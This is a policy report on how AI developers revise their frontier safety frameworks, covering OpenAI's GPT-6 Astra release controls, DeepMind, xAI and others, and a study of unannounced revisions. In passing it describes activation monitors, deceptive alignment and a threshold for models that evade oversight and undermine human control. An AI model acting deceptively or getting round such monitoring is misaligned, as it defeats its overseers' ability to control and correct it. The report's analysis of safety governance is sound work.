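- Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This applies to tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) whenever they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.
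- After a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still delaying its largest planned run.

OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical.

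OpenAI released Astra under version 2 of the framework. *Path to Astra* applied that version's test and concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not mention the rival-release clause. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it needed to go beyond this framework. It had expected to update the text before any model reached Critical, but did not.

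Many of the specific safeguards were new. Version 2 lists refusals, monitoring and restricted access as examples of possible safeguards, but leaves the details open. For Astra, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also added monitors to the public product that can stop a task if the model appears to be acting without authorisation. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 2 gives no figure for judging whether 91.5% is enough.

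It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new controls, while much of the rest stayed paused. Work that met those controls could go ahead if they amounted to a Critical standard, but all of the training and testing should have stopped if OpenAI first needed to specify a complete standard. OpenAI could also argue that the rule did not apply until it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, when the controls were already in place. The text allows all three readings, and OpenAI decides which to use.

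### Rules outside the framework

OpenAI continued to publish new safety practices after the release without revising the framework. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was also working on "a framework to codify these practices", which may become the next Preparedness Framework.

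On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described its safeguards at three stages: research, internal use and public release. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, that OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and that a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The August monitoring rules covered certain kinds of training and testing, but by November OpenAI was monitoring all use of its frontier models in research.

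The framework's categories stayed the same throughout. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a newer pair of models, came out on 17 November and still uses the three tracked categories and the High and Critical levels. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, but describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

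A low revision rate is therefore poor evidence that a company's practices are stable. If OpenAI had issued its August, September and November documents as numbered versions of the framework, its rate would be about 1.3 revisions a year, four times the actual figure. Anthropic put its rules for Risk Reports in the policy itself, so each change to them required a new version, which explains part of the gap between the two companies' rates.

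OpenAI's approach makes its rules harder for outsiders to track. Version 2 has a changelog, but a reader who wants the current rules also has to find the later posts and work out which still apply. Version 2 also lets employees report suspected violations of "this policy", or concerns about its implementation, and OpenAI promises to investigate, but this process may not cover a rule that appears only in a blog post.

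The interpretation of a framework can also change without a visible revision to its text. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that can produce a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain this for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, but people could disagree several years later about what counts as an equivalent step. Anthropic clarified its research threshold in new versions of its policy, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can settle such questions without changing the framework.

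A low rate of revision also doesn't show that a company has committed itself firmly, since version 2 leaves so much to OpenAI's judgement. But the framework seems to have constrained the company in August 2026. OpenAI could have raised the cyber threshold before Astra reached it, but it applied a 16-month-old threshold to its most capable model and delayed parts of that model's development. However, OpenAI had just had a serious security incident and cited both the incident and Astra's results when it explained the slowdown, so it is unclear how much the framework would have achieved on its own.

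## Google DeepMind, xAI and the other developers

Besides Anthropic, only Google DeepMind and xAI have revised their frameworks more than once. Google DeepMind has made three revisions, and xAI has made four if its drafts count. Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI have each made one, and the other five developers have apparently made none.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The intervals between them were 263, 230 and 207 days, or about seven to nine months, while Anthropic's have ranged from 27 to 392 days. If the April 2026 version, 3.1, is still current, Google DeepMind has revised its framework an average of 1.2 times a year, about half as often as Anthropic.

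Intervals this even suggest that Google DeepMind revises on a schedule rather than in response to particular models, although there are only three of them. The company revises more often than it has promised to, since version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) only requires it to review the text at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has become inadequate. On 5 December 2026 that version was 232 days old, so a fifth version would be about due. The company had not listed one by late July. The thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, are still of the kinds in version 3.1.

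Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the first version of its framework, these covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The second version dealt with misuse and deceptive alignment, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing its own. Google DeepMind's approach to deceptive alignment was exploratory and consisted of warning levels for when a model starts to reason deceptively.

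*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework would include a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. Both developers had revised their frameworks after testing and consultation, but they reached opposite conclusions about much the same risk. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind labels the manipulation threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

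Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews in version 3.0. It already required a safety case, a detailed argument that the risks are manageable, before publicly launching a model that had reached a relevant threshold. For models that reach the thresholds for automating AI research, it now also requires one before large-scale internal use.

At the same time it rewrote one of those research thresholds, and Zhu quotes both wordings. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Since version 3.0, the model must already have been used to do this, so Google DeepMind cannot say that a model has crossed the threshold until the acceleration has happened. The comparison is now with "historical rates", with no figure. Anthropic made its equivalent test more exact over two revisions,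 and that test can be met if Anthropic merely expects progress to double. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds a little below each Critical Capability Level to give earlier warning, but it can move them without revising the framework. In its October report, it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though models were automating some parts of the work.

Version 3.0 was also the first to let Google DeepMind consider other companies' models when deciding whether to release its own. The reasoning resembles OpenAI's for the rival-release clause, but Google DeepMind attached fewer conditions. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using its clause, whereas Google DeepMind treats other companies' models as one factor in its assessment. Anthropic followed in February 2026, so within about ten months all three companies had changed their frameworks to take rivals' behaviour into account.

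In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to discover and use facts about the setting it runs in. A model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level when the company cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Models at either level go through a risk assessment before general release. Earlier versions of the framework mostly required this assessment only at the higher thresholds.

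In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI considered the update a meaningful improvement, largely because of this lower tier. But the reviewer pointed out that the two weapons thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google DeepMind does not explain the boundary between them. The reviewer also found the definition of the stealth level vague. If the reviewer is right, the company could change what these levels mean in practice without revising the framework's text.

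Google DeepMind raised its security standard in the same revision. For models that reach a misuse threshold, it had recommended the second of RAND's five security levels. It now recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, through measures such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour. Anthropic, by contrast, had excluded more insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard a year earlier. Google DeepMind's standard is only a recommendation. The company can accept lower security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks.

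Outsiders cannot tell who approves these revisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, but the next version replaced these with an "appropriate governance function", as Zhu notes. For updates to the framework itself, version 3.1 refers to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". Its new governance section is one short paragraph and names nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI both specify who decides on changes to their frameworks.

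### xAI

xAI has published five versions in under two years. It has not published an account of any of its changes, so the history below rests on the texts and on Zhu's comparison of them. The counts of material changes are Zhu's and include new commitments.

| Date | Days since previous version | Material changes | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (draft) | – | – | First version, for future models only |
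| 20 February 2025 (draft) | 10 | 1 | Almost none |
| 20 August 2025 | 181 | 34 | No longer a draft; covers xAI's models in general |
| 30 December 2025 | 132 | 9 | New title; statement of compliance with California's law |
| 30 June 2026 | 182 | 44 | Manipulation added; terms from the EU's code of practice; no more numerical thresholds |

If no later version exists, xAI's rate is 2.2 revisions a year, close to Anthropic's. The rate is 1.5 if the drafts are left out and the count starts in August 2025. The two drafts could also be counted as one document, which would leave three revisions. xAI introduced the first as the "first draft iteration" of its framework (xAI, 2025) and used the same words for the second ten days later (xAI, 2025).

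Both drafts of xAI's framework covered only models "not currently in development", so they applied to none of the company's models that were already available or being built. xAI also promised an updated version within three months but took six. The August text, which xAI (2025) no longer called a draft, covers the development, deployment and release of "AI models such as Grok", xAI's chatbot, making it the first xAI framework that could constrain an existing model.

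Two days after publishing the framework, xAI replaced the file without changing the date on it. The only difference Zhu found was that xAI had removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, from the list of organisations it had worked with to identify topics for its biological-weapons filters.

xAI's August version had two numerical thresholds for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when someone asks neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. A critic writing in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called these thresholds "near-meaningless", and observed that the limit on dishonesty applied to every model regardless of its abilities or use. A model that lied in 49 tests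 out of 100 would have passed. The critic also complained that xAI did not say whether it had met its limit on restricted questions.

xAI (2025) kept these thresholds in the December version but changed the title from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework". It also stated that the text complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect two days later. Most of the framework did not change, and five of the nine material changes were additions.

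The June 2026 revision made much bigger changes. xAI (2026) added harmful manipulation as a fourth area of risk, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also replaced the numerical thresholds with a judgement, "incorporating a margin of security", about whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. xAI now refers to benchmarks without naming them when it describes how it assesses each risk. The old thresholds were lenient, especially the one for dishonesty, but an outsider with access to the tests could have checked whether xAI met them.

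xAI's treatment of cyberattacks shows a revision following a change in the facts. In December 2025 it reported that outside testers had found its models less capable at attacking computer systems than a human professional. On that basis it relied on its basic refusal policy, under which models decline requests that show clear criminal intent. Six months later xAI wrote that frontier models working as agents could already give attackers meaningful help with finding weaknesses, writing exploits and running campaigns. It now tests its models' cyber abilities as agents, trains them to resist attempts to talk them round, and uses filters and monitoring as well. The framework needed to change here, because the December policy depended on an assessment that would soon be out of date.

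xAI also widened the decisions that depend on its risk assessment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in the August 2025 text but none for halting development. Under the June 2026 version, xAI will continue developing a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026, after SpaceX acquired it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The June framework still bears the old name.

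### Meta, Microsoft and Naver

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025 and replaced it on 7 April 2026 with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it labels version 2. Zhu counts 49 commitments in the first text and 57 additions in the second, the most in any revision Zhu traced. Meta made more material changes in this revision than xAI made in its first three revisions combined.

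Meta also changed what happens when a model reaches its High threshold. In its changelog, Meta lists the old measure as "Do not release" and the new one as "Deploy with mitigations". The difference is smaller than it sounds, because staff also had to reduce the risk to a moderate level under the first version. Meta now says it will not release such a model without strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand adversarial attacks well enough to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Zhu codes the change as a weakening but flags that part of it is stricter.

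Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework dates from 8 February 2025, and the company revised it once, in February 2026, changing 13 of 40 commitments and adding eight. Microsoft had promised to discuss explicitly every six months how the framework might need to improve, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. It said this change aligned the schedule with its regulatory obligations. If so, a legal minimum led Microsoft to relax a stricter voluntary promise. Microsoft can still hold these discussions more often, and even under the old schedule it went a year without revising the framework.

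Naver took the longest to revise its framework, at 750 days. It published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024 and version 2.0 on 7 July 2026. In the first version, Naver aimed to evaluate its AI systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Version 2.0 replaces that schedule with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards, with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact.

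Both figures, three months and sixfold, also appear in the first version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic dropped its three-month limit in October 2024, and Naver kept its three-month goal for almost 21 months after that. There is no evidence that Naver took the interval from Anthropic, or that the goal led to rushed testing at Naver too. Even so, lock-in among voluntary frameworks would look roughly like this, with one company dropping an early design after a year's experience and another keeping it.

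### The developers with a single version

Magic, G42, Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA had made no revisions by late July 2026. The newest document in Zhu's collection dates from 29 July, so they may have made revisions in the following four months. Magic came closest in July 2024, when it replaced its file 18 days after publication. Its policy has a trigger at a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability. Magic updated the scores of other models that it had used to justify the trigger, but did not change the trigger itself.

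METR found some provision for updates in all twelve frameworks, including those of these five companies. G42 described its list of dangerous capabilities as "an initial list". A stated intention to revise a framework is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will do so.

The way the companies wrote their frameworks may partly explain why some have not been revised. Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote theirs, or announced that they would, when models came close to thresholds that were hard to apply or had no adequate safeguards specified. Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds on METR's reading, so a new model cannot cause that problem for them. Magic, G42 and Amazon do have thresholds, and their lack of revisions could mean either that they have no model near one or that they are giving their frameworks little attention.

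None of the twelve developers appears to have formally withdrawn its framework. Meta and xAI have replaced theirs under new titles, and OpenAI has announced a replacement. Magic and G42 are less certain, because Zhu obtained their latest texts from the Internet Archive and the other ten from the companies. Magic and G42 may have taken the documents down without announcing it, or only moved them.

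### The twelve developers compared

The rows for Anthropic and OpenAI are current to December 2026 and the others to late July. The drafts are included in xAI's total.

| Developer | First version | Latest version | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 8 July 2026 (3.4) | 8 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 17 April 2026 (3.1) | 3 |
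| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 15 April 2025 (2) | 1 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 7 July 2026 (2.0) | 1 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 7 April 2026 (2) | 1 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | February 2026 | 1 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 2 July 2024 | 0 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 6 February 2025 | 0 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 9 February 2025 | 0 |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | 11 February 2025 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | 17 February 2025 | 0 |

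Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind made 15 of the 19 revisions. These three companies average 2.0 revisions a year, while the other nine average 0.2, or about one every five years. Both rates are revisions divided by the combined age of the group's frameworks on 5 December 2026, assuming that the table includes every version issued since July. Choosing the three busiest companies after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but the gap is nearly tenfold. Without xAI's drafts, the three companies would still have made 13 of 17 revisions.

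Only a few companies revise their frameworks often. The complaint that safety frameworks change too often to bind anyone therefore applies far more to Anthropic and xAI than to Amazon or NVIDIA, whose frameworks have no recorded changes since February 2025. The same is true of the reassurance that frameworks improve through constant updating.

More developers may be starting to revise their frameworks, though. Ten of the 19 revisions came in 2026. Anthropic made five of those, but Microsoft, Meta and Naver each revised their frameworks for the first time between February and July.

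## What the revisions changed and what developers disclosed

Some of the 19 revisions rewrote most of a framework, and others changed very little. Zhu measured how much each revision changed by comparing the old and new texts one commitment at a time, then checked how many of the changes a reader could have learned about from the developer's description of the revision.

### How Zhu traced the changes

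Zhu's collection contains 43 framework texts from the twelve developers: 31 labelled versions, nine re-uploads that kept the same label and three Korean texts from Naver. It also lists nine companion documents, which help readers check whether a commitment removed from a framework was kept elsewhere. Three of these are early versions of Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic has withdrawn those texts and left only a changelog, so outsiders cannot check whether the changelog is accurate.

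Zhu traced 12 of the 19 revisions. Anthropic published redlines for five others, so their silent revision rate is zero by definition. The remaining two are Anthropic's version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0.

For each commitment in an earlier text, Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Zhu then searched the later text for additions. This produced 710 records, including 173 additions. A commitment that lasted through several revisions has a record for each revision, so some of xAI's commitments appear four times.

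Many of the coding decisions depend on a single verb. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and plain statements of current practice above "aim to", "aim to" above "may", and "may" above "recommend". In version 2.0 of its framework, for example, Google DeepMind wrote that a safety case "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Under Zhu's ranking, this change is a weakening, even if the company's staff carried on as before.

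### The silent revision rate

Zhu classified each material change by what someone would learn from reading only the developer's account of the revision. A change is announced if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group of commitments it belongs to, but gives no direction or substance. It is silent if the account mentions neither. Changelogs, announcement posts and redlines count as accounts, but employees' personal comments do not.

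There are two versions of the rate, which differ in how they treat partial announcements:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

M is the number of material changes in a revision, including additions. S is the number of these changes that are silent, and P is the number that are partially announced.

For example, the Beta version of OpenAI's framework contained 41 commitments. In version 2, the only revision, OpenAI weakened, removed or moved 30 of them, strengthened two and left nine materially unchanged. It also added ten, so M is 30 + 2 + 10 = 42. In its account of the revision, OpenAI announced 18 of these changes, partially announced 14 and did not mention ten. The strict rate is (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%, and the lenient rate is 10 / 42, or 24%.

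The rival-release clause is among the 18 announced changes because OpenAI's changelog has an entry for it. One of the ten silent changes concerns outside testing. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and Zhu found no mention of the change in the changelog's twelve entries.

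In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its AI research threshold. Whether this counts as a silent change depends on which of the two rates is used. In the announcement, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels. Readers would learn that definitions had changed, but would probably expect them to be more exact than before. In the framework itself, Google DeepMind listed the dates of earlier versions without describing any changes. Zhu codes the removal as partially announced, so it counts as silent only on the strict reading.

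Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight traced revisions that came with a developer's account of what changed. Developers announced 140 of these changes and did not mention 118. They partially announced the other 134, about a third, by indicating roughly which part of the framework had changed without saying how. The share of changes not fully announced (the strict rate) is therefore 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%. The share not mentioned at all (the lenient rate) is 30%, with an interval of 26% to 35%.

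xAI's four revisions are not in these figures, because a company that publishes no account has no rate under these definitions. This is generous to xAI. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the overall rates would rise to 71% and 43%.

The rates also depend on what counts as one change. A changelog entry about a whole section may not identify each commitment it covers, so splitting a section into more commitments tends to raise the rate. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

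### How much of each framework changed

Zhu does not report what share of the existing commitments each revision changed, so the shares in the table were calculated for this report from the study's counts, as (weakened + strengthened) / earlier commitments. "Weakened" includes commitments the developer removed or moved elsewhere. The shares exclude added commitments.

| Revision | Earlier commitments | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Share changed | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
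|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 78% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 87% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 78% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 73% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 41% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 49% | 67% | 42% |
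| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 33% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 88% | 71% | 25% |
| xAI 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% | – | – |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 64% | – | – |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9% | – | – |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% | – | – |

Seven of the twelve revisions changed more than 60% of the existing commitments. Naver's 88% is the least reliable figure, because Zhu had only a short summary page for the first version.

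The revisions left out of the table are probably smaller. As a check on redlines, Zhu also traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, compared with 86 in the previous revision. Anthropic weakened four of its 60 existing commitments (7%), kept the other 56 and added one.

Adding up these shares gives a rough measure of how fast a framework is rewritten. Anthropic's three traced revisions changed 78%, 87% and 7% of its commitments, or about half a framework a year over the policy's 3.2 years. OpenAI's single revision amounts to about a quarter of a framework a year. Anthropic revises seven times as often as OpenAI, but by this measure it has rewritten its commitments only about twice as fast. Including Anthropic's five untraced revisions would raise that to around two and a half times as fast if each were the size of version 3.1.

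### Weakening and strengthening

When developers changed an existing commitment, they usually weakened it. Zhu classes 230 of 306 such changes (75%) as weakenings. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer is left out, so no single company is responsible for the result. The share is still 70% without the mixed cases, which Zhu codes as weakenings.

But the 75% excludes the 173 commitments that developers added in the same revisions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. The Future of Life Institute likewise describes the frameworks that the largest developers published and updated before the legal deadlines as "fuller". A framework can therefore cover more subjects while many of its older promises become looser. The 75% matters more to someone who relied on an existing promise, because a new commitment on another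 subject does not replace it. Neither figure shows whether a framework as a whole became weaker, since trivial and important promises count equally.

Weakenings were a minority in three revisions: Meta's (46%), Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (38%), and xAI's small update of December 2025, which weakened one existing commitment and strengthened three.

Google DeepMind's version 3.1 also has the lowest strict rate, 48%. It came with less publicity than the company's earlier versions and, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, was the only one without a press release. Google DeepMind listed the changes in the document itself and added a short note to the post by Flynn and colleagues about the previous version. Zhu found that the company clearly announced eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings.

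One commitment that Google DeepMind loosened in version 3.1 was its promise to revise the framework. In version 3.0, it promised that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", but in version 3.1 it promised only that the framework will be "reviewed" that often.

### What the developers' accounts left out

On the strict reading, developers did not disclose 70% of weakenings and 74% of removals, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu found the same tendency within seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. The exception was Anthropic's version 2.0, where the company identified weakenings somewhat more often than strengthenings.

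The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers mentioned the general area of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make clear that they had loosened something. For instance, Microsoft's changelog describes "adjusting" how often the company discusses improvements to its framework, without mentioning that the interval had doubled.

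Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that the people who write a changelog may know only about the changes they intended to make. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar problem of specialisation in the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Specialisation would explain why accounts have gaps, but not why weakenings are harder to find than strengthenings. The second explanation, that organisations may present themselves to outsiders more favourably than their conduct justifies, would explain that difference. But Zhu does not infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may just be keen on the new parts of a policy. The evidence for a deliberate pattern is weak, because there are only 54 strengthenings to compare and the lenient reading shows no difference.

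Some unannounced changes were important. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety requirements. In version 2.0, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. It could use interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. A narrower promise to pause training remained until version 3.0, 16 months later. Anthropic explained at length why it removed that promise, and the removal was widely reported.

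Disclosure was also mixed for version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues cite it as evidence that a company can revise its framework openly, because Anthropic published extensive reasoning for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. Zhu counts 58 of the revision's 86 material changes as silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. These findings are compatible because Anthropic's account, which was more than 14,000 words long, explained the main decision thoroughly but did not go through the individual commitments.

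Anthropic did not identify some changes, including its removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits to its compliance framework without telling readers where to find them. It announced that it would publish Risk Reports every three to six months, but not that it had dropped the rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

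Longer accounts do not seem to help much. Across the eight revisions, the correlation between an account's length and the strict rate is only −0.24. The number of separate items has a stronger correlation, −0.58, and Zhu concludes that listing changes matters more than describing them at length. This evidence is weak, because the correlation falls to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes to be covered. Lists of changes also had a strict rate of 61%, only slightly better than the 70% for prose accounts, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance among eight revisions.

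A redline discloses changes more completely than a written summary, partly because it marks every edit by definition. When Anthropic revised its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, while its two written summaries did not disclose two of them on the strict reading. But a redline does not show which edits matter, and six of the 15 passages marked in this one were editorial. Zhu found that, for two of the five material changes, Anthropic did not state anywhere whether the commitment had become looser or tighter. Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every material change and its direction.

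### Changes without a new version number

Developers replaced nine files without changing the label, which is a separate problem because a reader may not know there are two versions to compare. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each replaced two files this way, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Magic each replaced one.

Most of these replacements were harmless. Anthropic added a link in one file, and a line disappeared from the table of contents in the other. OpenAI changed some punctuation and removed a duplicated passage. Microsoft fixed garbled words, such as "lor" for "low or".

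In the one file with material changes, Meta replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" in its condition for withholding a model. It also changed an "i.e." to an "e.g." in its definition of a new kind of harm, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu codes that edit as not material, but another coder might disagree. Different texts therefore carry the label 1.1, and anyone quoting that version needs to give the date of their copy.

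Re-uploads would distort a count of revisions. Including all nine would raise the total from 19 to 28 and give Magic a revision rate above zero. It would also double OpenAI's rate, largely because of punctuation changes. Including only the one that made a material change would raise the total to 20 and give Meta two revisions instead of one. There may also be re-uploads that nobody saved. The silent revision rate excludes all re-uploads because it compares only labelled versions.

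### How reliable the figures are

The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding, and Zhu then settled the doubtful cases. Later checks also used Claude models: three repeats of the full coding, a blind recoding of 249 disputed records, and a coding of 50 sampled records by two other Claude models. Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the silent revision rate, so a check by people, or by another company's model, would be valuable.

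In the sample, the two models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less on whether a developer had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On announcements, the models scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial.

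This had little effect on the strict rate. The two models' codes gave 52% and 55% for the sample, compared with 58% from Zhu's. The lenient rate was much less stable during the study because it depends heavily on how generously someone reads a vague changelog entry. It fell from 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed records to 30% at the end of the study, mainly because Zhu decided that many vague entries did point to the changes in question. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% over the same period.

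The sample is also small, with eight accounts from six developers. Zhu did not apply the method to other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. A bank or an airline might do no better when it revises its safety or risk policies.

### Public text and internal practice

Stelling and colleagues also found weakening, using a different method. They were scoring the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for good risk management when xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions, so they compared the old and new versions' scores.

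In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications and that it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind had listed the evidence it would use to monitor a model after release, including attempted misuse and further tests of its safeguards. It replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring". It also merged two cybersecurity thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one without any. Both companies lost points on the affected criteria.

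Other developers lost points for earlier changes. Stelling and colleagues marked OpenAI down for dropping the Beta's safety drills and its programme for finding unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. They also noted that Google DeepMind had abandoned the fixed testing schedule and target implementation date set in its first version. This observation partly fills a gap in Zhu's study, which did not trace the revision from version 1.0 to 2.0.

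Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can change the text of its framework without changing what it does. It might improve its internal procedures while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse. It might also leave a strong promise in the document and ignore it. Counts of weakened commitments therefore measure what a company has promised in public, and outsiders would need independent audits to find out what it does.

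xAI's Grok 4 shows how far the two can diverge. The company released the model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and test results, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also report that Grok 4 exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that xAI removed those thresholds from the text it published the following month. Since the drafts covered only future models, they may never have applied to Grok 4.

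## Frameworks that California and the EU require

California has required developers to follow their own safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. It had no such law when xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised. The European Union has similar rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. In all three places, the law requires a framework, but the company writes it and decides when to change it.

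### The revision duties

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a framework if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and how it will revisit and update the framework.

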